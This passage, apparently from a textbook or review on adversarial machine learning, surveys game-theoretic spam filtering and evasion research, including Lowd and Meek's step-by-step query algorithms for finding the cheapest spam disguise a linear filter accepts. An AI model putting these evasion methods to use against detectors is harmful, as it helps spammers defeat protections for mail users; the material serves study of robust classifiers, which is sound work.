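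With a real vocabulary, the number of possible originals can be enormous. Assuming that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps, Dalvi and colleagues prove that if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise for some original, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for any message partway between the two. The learner can therefore shorten the search by starting with originals that differ from x′ in a single feature. Adding up only these gives a lower bound on the sum, and the bound worked well enough in the experiments to use by itself.

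### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two public collections. Ling-Spam holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list, while Email-Data holds 642 legitimate messages and 789 spam. They simulated three senders, each with a gain of 20 per delivered message. The first could add words at a price of 1 each. The second could add text at a price of 0.1 per character, so the gain from one delivery covered 200 characters. The third could replace words with synonyms from a lexical database at a price of 1 each.

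The table gives the number of Ling-Spam's 481 spam messages that got through.

| Sender's changes | Ordinary filter, penalty 10 | Corrected filter, penalty 10 | Ordinary filter, penalty 1,000 | Corrected filter, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – | 165 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Against added text, the correction restored the filter's performance to its level before the attack. Against synonyms, it recovered most of the loss. The ordinary filter wrongly blocked one or two legitimate messages in every test, while the corrected filter blocked only one across all the tests, in the synonym test with the lowest penalty. Consistent with the example, Dalvi and colleagues explain that spam senders no longer send unaltered spam, so the filter can deliver legitimate mail that resembles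 it. A difference of one or two messages in 2,412 is weak evidence for this explanation, but the mechanism makes sense.

In these tests the sender behaved exactly as modeled in the corrected filter, so the results measure how much the correction helps when that model is right. They don't show how much the correction hurts if the sender behaves differently.

### Known prices and a single response

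In the two-word example, the ordinary filter's average utility against the sender who adds "meeting" is −0.275 per message, and the corrected filter's is 0.525. But the corrected filter lets plain spam through. If the sender goes back to sending messages with only "free", 92% of spam arrives and the corrected filter's utility falls to −0.195. The same thing happens if the provider has the prices wrong. A sender for whom adding a word costs 25 would never have altered anything, and the corrected filter would have let its spam through.

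A provider that expects the sender to respond to the new filter as well should commit to blocking every message that contains "free", the best of the 16 possible filters on two words. This filter's utility is 0.25, less than the corrected filter appears to offer, but a sender who can only add words can't evade it. It is the Stackelberg choice, whereas the corrected filter is a best response to a sender who is still responding to the old filter.

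Dalvi and colleagues assume that each player knows all of the other's parameters, which they call unlikely in practice, though they think rough guesses are plausible. They also acknowledge that they focus on one move by each side. When they let the game continue, with the sender learning a new naive Bayes model from the filter's decisions in each round, the learner's utility on Ling-Spam alternated between two values. The sender added the most innocent-looking words, and the filter learned that these words now occurred in spam. The sender then dropped them, so they looked innocent again and the cycle repeated. The corrected filter still did better than an ordinary one in every round.

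Solving for an equilibrium directly would avoid the cycle, but the number of strategies makes this very hard. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters, a number with 309 digits. Dalvi and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists when every change costs either one unit or an infinite amount, and that it can be found in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But that number doubles with each added feature, and the method also needs the exact probability of every message. To avoid these problems, later work on simultaneous play restricts the players' choices in other ways.

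### The cheapest message that the filter accepts

To respond optimally to a filter, a sender has to know how it classifies messages, and spam senders rarely do. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and ask what a sender could learn from a probing attack, using their own account with the email provider. Each test message is a *query*, from which the sender learns one bit of information, namely whether the filter blocked the message.

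Their adversary has a cost function a(x) on messages. For an ideal sales pitch x₀ they use

a(x) = Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|,

where cᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name would probably cost more than removing most other words. The *minimal adversarial cost* of a filter f is the smallest value of a(x) among all the messages that f accepts:

MAC(f, a) = min a(x) over all x with f(x) = 0.

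The adversary knows one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The adversary must find an accepted message that costs at most k times the MAC, for some fixed k, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the other inputs.

This problem does not include the learner's loss. The filter is fixed, and the definition does not depend on its accuracy. A filter that blocked all mail except one obscure message might have a very high MAC but would be useless, so a provider should not maximise the MAC alone. Under the sender's rule in the earlier game, a sender whose ideal message is blocked, and who values delivery at v, disguises the message only when the MAC is below v. A provider that wants to deter the sender needs to raise the MAC above v without blocking too much legitimate mail.

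The difficulty of the search depends on both the filter and the cost function. If every message has the same cost, the sender can use the accepted message it already has and needs no queries. At the other extreme, suppose the filter accepts only two messages, one that the sender knows and another with a much lower cost. The filter blocks every other message, so the sender can only find the second one by guessing. With 20 yes-or-no features, that means searching among about a million messages.

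### Searching against a linear filter

Most spam filters of the time, including naive Bayes, were *linear*, meaning they blocked a message when a weighted sum of its features, Σ wᵢxᵢ, exceeded a threshold T. When the features are continuous, Lowd and Meek's algorithm estimates the weights and then uses them.

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the accepted message. At some point the answer flips, which shows that the last feature changed has a non-zero weight, and whether the weight is positive or negative.
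2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving to find a message very close to the boundary between blocked and accepted.
3. From a point near the boundary, see how far each of the other features has to move before the answer flips. A feature that has to move twice as far has half the weight.
4. Pick the feature with the largest |wᵢ| / cᵢ, and move the ideal message along that feature alone until the filter accepts it.

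The last step works because spending one unit of money on feature i lowers the score by |wᵢ| / cᵢ. Suppose the ideal message is 6 points over the threshold. A feature with weight 3 and price 2 has to move by 2 units, which costs 4. A feature with weight 2 and price 1 has to move by 3 units, which costs 3, so changing it is cheaper despite its smaller weight. Splitting the change between the two would cost between 3 and 4. Lowd and Meek prove that the algorithm gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε > 0, with polynomially many queries.

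Words are harder to handle because each is either present or absent, so the sender can't put the whole change into one of them. Even deciding whether a given word can affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, so probably no fast method exists. But Lowd and Meek give a guarantee for the case where each changed word adds 1 to the sender's cost. Their algorithm starts from the accepted message and lists how it differs from the ideal one. It tries undoing each change and keeps the result if the message still passes. Then it tries replacing each pair of changes with a single new one, under the same condition. It stops when neither step shortens the list.

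The final message has at most twice as many changes as necessary. Suppose the score must fall by R and m changes would be enough, so the best of them lowers the score by at least R/m. Now suppose the algorithm has stopped with more than 2m changes. If every pair of these lowered the score by at least R/m, m pairs would lower it by R, and the algorithm could have undone a leftover change. So some pair must lower the score by less than R/m, and the algorithm could have replaced it with the best of the m changes. (If the two sets of changes overlap, the same argument works on the changes they don't share.) The argument counts changes, so it wouldn't hold if some words cost more than others.

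Lowd and Meek tried a faster version of this algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. One filter was a naive Bayes model and the other a maximum entropy model, both linear classifiers. The filters used about 290,000 features, but the simulated sender could mostly change only words from one of three lists: a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common words, or 1,000 random words. They ran each combination 1,000 times.

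| Word list and filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
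| Random words, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The cost was never more than 1.5 times the minimum, below the guaranteed limit of 2 times. These figures exclude the runs in which the sender never found a word that changed the filter's answer (16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek think a real sender would usually solve this problem by changing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages.

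The maximum entropy filter cost less to evade than naive Bayes, apparently because more of its weights were large. If each word cost the sender 1 and delivery gained 20, as in the earlier experiments, a disguise of median cost would be worthwhile against the maximum entropy filter but not against naive Bayes.

The sender's cost function also leaves out the number of queries. Against naive Bayes, using the dictionary instead of the list of common words lowered the median number of changed words from 34 to 23 but raised the median number of queries from 25,000 to 261,000. A sender might make that many queries for a disguise it could reuse in a million messages, but would be unlikely to do so for a single message. Lowd and Meek add that they designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze, and that knowledge of spam could considerably reduce the number of queries.

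### How the form of the cost changes the number of queries

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the search to a much larger family of filters. They require only that either the set of blocked messages or the set of accepted ones be *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Linear filters qualify, and so do intrusion detectors that accept everything inside a sphere around normal traffic. Features are continuous, and the adversary's cost has the form

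a(x) = (Σ cᵢ |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

This is Lowd and Meek's cost when p = 1, and straight-line distance when p = 2 and the weights are equal. Changing 100 features by one unit each has a cost of 100 when p = 1 but only 10 when p = 2, so p = 2 favours small changes spread over many features.

When p = 1 and the blocked set is convex, the adversary can search for the MAC by querying a few messages at a time. With D features, the messages with cost at most C form a diamond-shaped body around x₀ with 2D corners, each of which differs from x₀ in a single feature. The adversary queries the corners. If the filter blocks all of them, it blocks the whole body by convexity, so the MAC is at least C. If the filter accepts a corner, the MAC is at most C. The adversary then repeats the test with C set to the geometric mean of the current bounds.

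Suppose the adversary knows that the MAC lies between 1 and 1,024 and wants to get within 10% of it. Seven rounds are enough, and with 100 features each round takes at most 200 queries, for a total of at most 1,400. Nelson and colleagues also give a version whose query count grows more slowly as the required accuracy increases, and prove that every method needs at least D queries in the worst case.

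The adversary needs only one low-cost point on the other side of the filter's boundary, so it never learns the full boundary. Mapping a general convex boundary can take a number of queries that is exponential in D.

With p = 2 and a convex blocked set, the picture changes completely. Nelson and colleagues prove that any method needs, in the worst case, at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

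queries to get within a factor of 1 + ε. For 100 features and an accuracy of 10%, this is about 2 × 10³⁷. Getting within a factor of two still takes over a million queries. The difference comes from the shape of the cost. The blocked corners guarantee only that the filter blocks the diamond between them, and the largest sphere that fits inside the diamond has a radius √D times smaller than the distance to the corners. Each further query extends the guaranteed region only near the queried point, and the number of such regions needed to cover a sphere grows exponentially with the number of features. An adversary that is content with a disguise costing about √D times the minimum, or ten times with 100 features, can still use the corners alone.

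If the accepted set is convex instead, a method based on random walks works for every p ≥ 1. It needs on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is polynomial, but it comes to ten billion with 100 features, so being "efficient" in the theoretical sense means little in practice here. Within this family of costs, Nelson and colleagues have a polynomial method whichever set is convex only when p = 1.

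The exponential bound offers a provider little reassurance, because it applies to the worst filter in the convex family. Linear filters are much easier to evade, since an adversary that has estimated their weights can calculate the minimum-cost change for p = 2 as well. The provider also doesn't choose the adversary's cost function. For edits to an email, the natural choice is p = 1, which is the easy case for the adversary.

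Practical obstacles may protect a filter better. Nelson and colleagues point out that the adversary may not know all the features or see the filter's answer to every query, and that it may be hard to write a real email with the features each query requires. Their search also isn't covert, since the queries all radiate from the message the sender wants to deliver. Both query papers leave open what happens when the filter adapts while the adversary is testing it.

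### Filters that choose at random

The search algorithms rely on the filter classifying the same message the same way every time, so a provider might randomize its answers. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) study this defence in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, after raising a broader objection to work on query bounds. A provider can only use a filter that it can learn from data. An attacker who collects enough of the filter's decisions can run the same learning method on them, and has an easier task than the provider because some filter in the family fits those decisions perfectly. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that reverse engineering is easy in practice, whether or not the filter is convex.

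The argument is sound for their definition of reverse engineering, which is making a copy that agrees with the filter on nearly all messages drawn from a given distribution. But Lowd and Meek's adversary needs one low-cost message that the filter accepts. A copy that is right about 99.9% of ordinary mail may still be wrong about a carefully disguised advertisement, which is unlikely to resemble ordinary mail. So the result doesn't overturn the exponential bound for p = 2, although it suggests that a sender can often get a good starting point without a clever search.

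Suppose the provider trains two filters and, independently for each message, uses the first with probability p and the second otherwise. (This p is unrelated to the exponent above.) The two filters disagree on a fraction Δ of messages. An attacker who copies the first filter mispredicts the provider's decision when the provider uses the second and the two disagree, which happens with probability (1 − p)Δ. An attacker who copies the second is wrong with probability pΔ. The better copy is therefore wrong with probability Δ · min(p, 1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

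However, two accurate filters can't disagree often. If each misclassifies 2% of messages, they disagree on at most 4%, and the attacker's copy is wrong at most 2% of the time. In Vorobeychik and Li's tests on Enron mail, each filter used half of the features. Randomising between the filters made copying less accurate, but the advantage shrank as the filters got more training data and became more alike.

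They then ask which p is best when the attacker uses its copy. For a targeted attack, they assume that the attacker finds a message that always gets past one of the filters and gets past the other with probability 1 − Δ. The best choice is to use each filter half the time, even if one is more accurate, and the attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. If Δ is 4%, the attack succeeds 98% of the time, compared with 100% against a single filter. Better filters are more alike, so randomising between them helps even less. When attacks are indiscriminate, the provider usually does best to use the more accurate filter all the time. Randomisation helps much less here than against targeted poisoning.

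Choosing between two filters at random interferes with the search for a low-cost disguise, because one query no longer settles whether a message passes. But the sender can repeat each query. With an even split, a message that one of the two filters blocks has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten times in a row, so ten repetitions show fairly reliably which messages both filters accept. This multiplies the number of queries by about ten, which is small compared with an exponential increase. Vorobeychik and Li note that an attacker who finds a message that every filter misjudges succeeds whatever the probabilities are.

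Their model has no manipulation cost, and adding one lets randomisation deter some senders, which it otherwise can't do. Suppose a disguise that passes only the first filter costs 4, one that passes only the second costs 5, and one that passes both costs 8. If delivery is worth 6, the sender makes a profit of 2 against the first filter alone or 1 against the second. If the provider instead picks one of the two filters at random with equal probability, the disguise for both loses 2, and the one for the first filter earns 3 on average and costs 4, so the sender gives up. If delivery is worth 20, the sender uses the disguise for both and makes 12. Randomising therefore deters senders with little to gain and only raises the cost for the others. A provider could get the same deterrence without randomness by blocking whatever either filter blocks, but it would then block more legitimate mail.

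## Spam senders who want delivery, not errors

The game of Dalvi and colleagues stops after one response, and when they let it continue, the two sides' responses cycled. Brückner and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium. In their *static prediction game*, the provider picks a filter at the same time as the sender picks its alterations, and each player has its own cost function.

### The two cost functions

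The provider has n old messages x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of numbers (features) that record which words occur in it. Here the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A filter is a list of word weights w. It gives a message x the score w · x, the sum of each weight times the matching feature, and blocks the message if the score is positive.

The sender's move is a set of altered messages x′₁, …, x′ₙ, one for each old message, with the labels unchanged. In the versions that Brückner and colleagues test, the costs are

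Learner: Σ aᵢ ℓ_L(w · x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_L · ½‖w‖²

Sender: Σ bᵢ ℓ_S(w · x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_S · (1/n) Σ ½‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where ‖ ‖ stands for straight-line length. The altered messages are not predictions of particular future emails. Nobody has the future mail yet, so the model takes the old mail and changes it the way a cost-minimising sender would change the new mail.

The positive numbers aᵢ and bᵢ are *instance weights*, which measure how much message i matters to each player. Each set adds up to 1, and the two sets may differ. The regularisation parameter ρ_L sets how heavily complexity counts against a filter, as λ did for the learner without an adversary. Similarly, ρ_S sets how heavily altering mail counts against the sender, and the term it multiplies is the manipulation cost.

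The main version of the game is *Nash logistic regression*. The learner has the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yz)), where y is a message's label and z is its score. This loss is small when the score has the right sign. The sender's loss is ln(1 + e^z) whatever the label, because every sender wants delivery.

| Message | Score | Learner's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, blocked | 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
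| Spam, delivered | −2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| Legitimate, blocked | 2 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Legitimate, delivered | −2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The players' losses are opposed for spam and identical for legitimate mail. Brückner's thesis *Prediction Games* (2012) also counts viruses and bacteria that evolve drug resistance as adversaries. They change the data that a model of the drug's success has to predict, but have no interest in the model's errors.

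### How far the sender moves a message

Suppose the filter w is fixed. Each altered message appears only in its own terms of the sender's cost, so the sender can deal with the messages one at a time. For message i it minimises

bᵢ ln(1 + e^(w · x′)) + (ρ_S / 2n) ‖x′ − x‖².

The slope of ln(1 + e^z) is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the score. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

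bᵢ σ(w · x′) w + (ρ_S / n)(x′ − x) = 0, and so x′ = x − n bᵢ σ(w · x′) w / ρ_S.

If every message has weight 1/n, and ρ is short for ρ_S, the best response is

x′ = x − σ(w · x′) w / ρ.

The altered message x′ appears on both sides of the equation, so the sender has to solve it numerically. The solution is unique because the sender's cost is strictly convex in x′. With a single feature, w = 1, x = 2 and ρ = 1, the message moves from 2 to about 1.23. If the message's weight doubles to 2/n, it moves to about 0.67, because the sender puts more effort into disguising a message that is worth more.

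A legitimate message that starts at −2 moves only to about −2.11. Its sender has little to gain because the filter would have delivered it anyway. The small change makes delivery more certain, which benefits both players.

The formula moves a message in the direction opposite to w, so the sender changes every word in proportion to its weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek's sender put the whole change into one feature, but a squared-distance cost is lower when the change is spread in small amounts over many features. This cost is rather artificial for real words, which are either present or absent.

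In both numerical examples, the altered spam still has a positive score, so the filter still blocks it. A sender in the game of Dalvi and colleagues would never incur a cost for such a change. The sender does so here because the smooth loss keeps falling as the score falls, even above the threshold. Suppose instead that the sender's loss were 1/n for a blocked message and zero for a delivered one, with the same manipulation cost. Moving the message from 2 to the threshold at 0 would cost 2/n and gain 1/n, so the sender would leave it unchanged. The sender would move a message that started at 1 to 0, whereas under the logistic loss it stops at about 0.40.

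A surrogate loss mainly makes the learner's problem easier to solve, but using one for the sender also assumes that the sender cares how low its spam score is. That assumption is easier to defend when the sender doesn't know the filter exactly, as in this game, because a lower score then improves the odds of delivery.

### Why an equilibrium exists

A simultaneous game may have no Nash equilibrium in which each player picks a definite move. Brückner and colleagues show that one exists if three conditions hold. The losses must be convex and smooth in the score, each player's penalty term must curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and each player must choose from a convex, closed and bounded set of moves.

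Under these conditions each player has exactly one best response to any move by the other, and that response changes continuously with the other player's move. Replacing each move in a pair with the best response to the other is therefore a continuous map from the set of possible pairs into itself. Because that set is convex, closed and bounded, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the map leaves some pair unchanged. Each move in that pair is the best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

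Emails don't quite meet the third condition. A message can't contain half a word, so the possible messages do not form a convex set. Brückner and colleagues let the sender make fractional changes anyway. They expect the resulting filter to be more defensive than necessary, because the modelled sender has more options than a real one, but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

### Why there may be several equilibria

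The players' shared interest in legitimate mail can create more than one equilibrium. Take a single legitimate message with one feature that starts at x = 0, and let ρ_L = ρ_S = 0.2. The sender can move the feature up or down, and the provider can treat either direction as the mark of good mail. If w = 1.18 and x′ = −1.18, the score is −1.39, the message arrives and neither player gains by changing alone. The same is true if both signs are reversed. (Doing nothing, with w = x′ = 0, is a third equilibrium.)

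If the provider prepares for one of these arrangements and the sender for the other, the score is +1.39 and the filter blocks a message that both players wanted delivered. Each player's loss is 1.61 instead of 0.22 because they failed to coordinate. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because any equilibrium move by one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium move by the other.

More regularisation removes the extra equilibria by increasing the penalty on either player for choosing values far from zero. In this example, only the equilibrium at zero remains once ρ_L ρ_S reaches 1/4.

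### The uniqueness theorem

Theorem 8 of Brückner and colleagues gives general conditions for the equilibrium to be unique, in addition to those for existence.

1. For every score and label, the two losses have the same curvature (second derivative).
2. The players' joint regularisation is strong enough: ρ_L ρ_S > τ² · Σ aᵢbᵢ / (λ_L λ_S).
3. Either the two players give every message the same weight, so that aᵢ = bᵢ, or the cost of altering one message does not depend on how the sender alters the others.

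Here λ_L and λ_S are the smallest curvatures of the two penalty terms, which are 1 and 1/n in the costs above. The remaining quantity is

τ = ½ · max |ℓ_L′(z, y) + ℓ_S′(z, y)|,

where ℓ′ is the slope of a loss with respect to the score and the maximum covers all possible messages and both labels.

The slope of a player's loss shows which way the player wants to push the score, and how strongly. τ measures how far the two players' slopes fail to cancel. If the players always push equally hard in opposite directions, τ is 0 and any positive amount of regularisation is enough.

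In Nash logistic regression, both slopes are σ(z) for legitimate mail, so their sum can approach 2. For spam the sum is σ(z) − σ(−z), which stays between −1 and 1. Legitimate mail therefore determines the bound on τ, which is just under 1. If all the mail were spam, τ would be below ½ and a quarter as much regularisation would be enough. This fits the example with one legitimate message, where the difficulty arose because the players agreed.

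The logistic losses have equal curvature, and the squared distance treats each message separately, so the first and third conditions hold. The second becomes

ρ_L ρ_S ≥ n Σ aᵢbᵢ.

With equal weights, the right-hand side is 1. If mail is easy to alter, so that ρ_S is small, the provider needs a large ρ_L to meet the condition, which means a simpler filter. Brückner and colleagues point out that this agrees with common sense, since old mail is then a poor guide to new mail and a closely fitted filter would do badly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with one message, it requires a product of 1, although 1/4 is enough.

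The theorem allows unequal weights, but they can greatly increase the joint regularisation it requires. Suppose there are 400 messages and both players put half of their total weight on the same message, spreading the rest evenly. Then n Σ aᵢbᵢ is about 100, and the theorem requires about a hundred times as much joint regularisation as with equal weights. If each player instead puts half of its weight on a different message, n Σ aᵢbᵢ is about 0.75, slightly less than the value of 1 for equal weights. So a message that both players value highly, such as an email that could empty a customer's account, makes the guarantee harder to obtain.

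### How the proof works, and the error in the first one

The proof collects the slopes of both players' costs, each taken with respect to that player's own choices, into one list g. Let p and q be two equilibria. At p, no player can lower its own cost by moving towards its part of q, so g(p) · (q − p) ≥ 0. The same argument at q gives g(q) · (p − q) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

(g(p) − g(q)) · (p − q) ≤ 0.

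If this product is positive for every two different points, p and q must be the same point. This holds if the matrix J of derivatives of g is *positive definite*, meaning vᵀJv > 0 for every non-zero list of numbers v.

Brückner and colleagues treat each message as a separate player and rescale its slopes by aᵢ/bᵢ, which does not affect the argument. They then split J into three parts. One contains the curvatures of the losses, and the theorem's first condition prevents it from making vᵀJv negative. Another combines the slopes of the losses with the regularisation, and the second condition makes it positive definite. The third contains any remaining curvature in the penalty terms, and the last condition prevents its contribution from being negative.

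Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had already published conditions for a unique equilibrium, but their proof was wrong. It split J into two matrices, showed that all the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the sum had the same property. Two small matrices show why this fails:

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Eigenvalues |
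|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 0, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 10, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| A + B | 2, 10 | 10, 2 | 12 and −8 |

The earlier proof had a second gap, because a nonsymmetric matrix can have all positive eigenvalues without being positive definite, and J is generally not symmetric in these games. For example, matrix A has positive eigenvalues, but v = (1, −1) gives vᵀAv = −8. The error left the earlier theorem unproven, though not necessarily false. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician, found it and became a co-author of the 2012 paper. The new proof uses positive definiteness throughout, and sums of positive definite matrices are positive definite.

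### Computing the equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues give two algorithms. The first calculates each player's best response to the current pair of moves, then goes only part of the way towards it, because repeatedly going the whole way could lead to a cycle. It chooses the step to reduce the total cost that the players could avoid by changing their moves separately, which is zero only at an equilibrium. The second follows the slopes of the two costs, taking a trial step to see where they lead before the real one.

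Brückner and colleagues also developed a *Nash support vector machine*. An ordinary support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yz), which is zero for messages that the filter classifies correctly with some margin. Only the remaining messages affect the filter, whereas in logistic regression every message has some influence. The hinge loss has a corner at yz = 1, so its curvature is undefined there and the theorem does not apply. They therefore replaced it with a "trigonometric loss", which is a straight line for confident mistakes, zero for confident correct predictions and a piece of a cosine curve in between. The sender again has the same loss with the label fixed at −1. The equilibrium is unique if ρ_L ρ_S > n Σ aᵢbᵢ, which is almost the same condition as before.

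An experiment tested the theorem by running the algorithms from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. Every run reached the same equilibrium when the regularisation met the theorem's condition, and also when the product ρ_L ρ_S was a quarter of the required value. With much weaker regularisation, some runs failed to converge and others began to reach different equilibria.

### The four pairings

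The main experiments used four collections of email. The largest, from an email service provider, had 169,612 messages received between 2007 and 2010. The others were a set of mailing lists with added spam (128,117 messages), the researchers' own mail (108,178) and the public TREC 2007 collection (75,496). Each filter trained on only 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a collection.

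Brückner and colleagues first compared four situations. The provider used either ordinary logistic regression or the Nash version, and the sender either left its mail unchanged or altered it to match the equilibrium. Each score is an F-measure averaged over 100 repetitions. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the share of blocked messages that are spam and the share of spam that the filter blocks, so a perfect filter scores 1.

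| Collection | Ordinary filter, mail unaltered | Nash filter, mail unaltered | Ordinary filter, mail altered | Nash filter, mail altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the attack lowers logistic regression's score by 0.045 and does not lower the Nash filter's. The Nash filter scores 0.033 lower than logistic regression if nobody alters the mail and 0.013 higher if the sender does, so on average it is the better choice only if an attack is at least 72% likely. On the mailing lists, where it scores 0.003 lower without an attack and 0.018 higher with one, a probability of 14% is enough. The Nash support vector machine has a smaller disadvantage on the provider's unaltered mail, scoring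 0.939 against 0.955 for an ordinary support vector machine. Under attack it also scores 0.939, against 0.928 for the ordinary one.

The model generated the altered mail in this test, so the Nash filter faced exactly the sender it was designed for. But that sender was responding to the Nash filter, and one who responded to the ordinary filter might have done more damage to it than the table shows.

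The equilibrium alterations look plausible in that they fall mostly on spam. On the provider's mail, the sender in Nash logistic regression added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and removed 31.2, but added only 0.7 to each legitimate message and removed 1.0. (These totals include fractions of words.) The model allows the sender to alter legitimate mail, but the sender has little reason to, because σ is small for messages that already have a low score. Brückner and colleagues note that most honest senders don't write with spam filters in mind, except perhaps newsletter senders.

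### Filtering the mail that came later

A more realistic test used the mail that arrived after the training period. Brückner and colleagues divided this mail in each collection into 20 consecutive periods and compared the filters in each period, which gives 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. They included Invar-SVM, a worst-case method that assumes a sender will delete the words whose removal most harms the filter, up to a limit that tuning set at 25 words per spam message. The table shows how often the method in each row did significantly better and significantly worse than the method in each column.

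| | Ordinary support vector machine | Logistic regression | Invar-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 57 better, 8 worse | 59 better, 5 worse | 57 better, 5 worse |
| Nash support vector machine | 65 better, 2 worse | 71 better, 2 worse | 57 better, 3 worse |
| Invar-SVM | 20 better, 30 worse | 29 better, 19 worse | – |

Invar-SVM, the worst-case method, lost to an ordinary support vector machine more often than it won, which supports the complaint that minimax can be too pessimistic. But Invar-SVM also assumes that the sender can only delete words, while the Nash filters let the sender add them too, and adding innocent words is a standard trick. A fairer test of the two views of the sender's motives would give both senders the same moves.

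The trigonometric loss doesn't explain the advantage of the Nash support vector machine. A filter trained with the same loss but no opponent did significantly better than the Nash machine in 2 comparisons and significantly worse in 74. It is harder to say how much of the advantage comes from predicting what senders do. Later mail differs from earlier mail for many reasons, including new subjects and new correspondents, and a filter trained on altered messages may cope better with change of any kind. On TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, the Nash filters had little or no advantage.

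The advantage also shrank as the number of training messages grew from 50 to 3,200, and the first algorithm took up to 150 times as long to train as the corresponding ordinary filter. The method therefore seems less suited to a large provider with millions of labelled messages.

### Weights and prices that nobody measured

Brückner and colleagues gave every message the same weight for both players in all their experiments, saying they had no information about the costs of particular messages. The two cost functions still differed, because the sender's loss ignored the label and included the cost of altering mail. The model allows some messages to be worth more than others, but the experiments didn't test this. They therefore can't show whether a filter with information about which spam was profitable would do better than one that treated all spam alike, or how much harm wrong weights would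 do.

The sender's penalty for altering mail was almost as hard to determine. To choose the regularisation parameters, Brückner and colleagues trained filters on the oldest messages and tested them on the next 2,000, hoping that senders had changed their behaviour between the two periods. This worked for the learner's parameter, but the sender's parameter had almost no effect on the F-measure for those 2,000 messages, even though it mattered more for later mail. They set the sender's parameter to 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, the values that did best across a wide range of settings for the learner.

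ρ_S largely determines the attack that the model predicts. In the earlier example, with w = 1 and x = 2, the message moves to the threshold at 0 when ρ_S is 0.25, to 1.23 when it is 1, and only to 1.89 when it is 8. The argument for playing a Nash equilibrium requires the provider to know both cost functions, and a provider that can't tell these senders apart doesn't know the sender's. Later models put a probability distribution over the opponent's unknown costs, and others let the provider commit to a filter first.

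### Randomised prediction games

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues let both players randomise their moves. The provider picks an average and a variance for each of the filter's weights, then draws the weights from a bell curve. The sender does the same for the features of each message. Each player minimises its expected cost.

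They also dropped the instance weights and gave the sender the loss max(0, 1 + yz), which is large whenever the filter is right. The sender of an order confirmation therefore incurs a large loss when the message arrives. This brings back the opposed aims that Brückner and colleagues had removed, although the sender is still penalized for altering messages.

Their game has at least one equilibrium, but they do not guarantee that it is unique, because their filter adds a constant to every score without penalising it. They could have added a penalty, but they argue against forcing uniqueness because stronger regularisation limits what the players can do and may make the filter less robust. Their choice of sender's loss makes this position easier to defend. Under that loss, the game with a single legitimate message has one equilibrium instead of the three it had under the logistic losses, because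 the players no longer have a shared interest to coordinate on.

Neither player gains from its own randomness in this game, because averaging a convex loss over random noise never makes it smaller, and the penalty terms grow with the variance. Each player therefore does best with the smallest variance allowed, which in the experiments was 10⁻⁶ for a filter weight and 10⁻³ for a message feature. In effect, the filter trains against messages with a small, fixed amount of noise. This differs from the randomised filters of Vorobeychik and Li, where the attacker responds to the provider's probabilities and uncertainty can hinder the attack.

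Rota Bulò and colleagues tested the result against a sender that does not play the equilibrium. Their attacker knows the filter completely and may change a fixed number of words, so it changes those with the largest weights. The spam test used 1,000 words from the TREC 2007 collection and measured the share of spam each filter caught when allowed to block 1% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, all the filters did about equally well. As the number of changes grew, only Invar-SVM and the randomised filter did better than an ordinary support vector machine; the Nash support vector machine did not.

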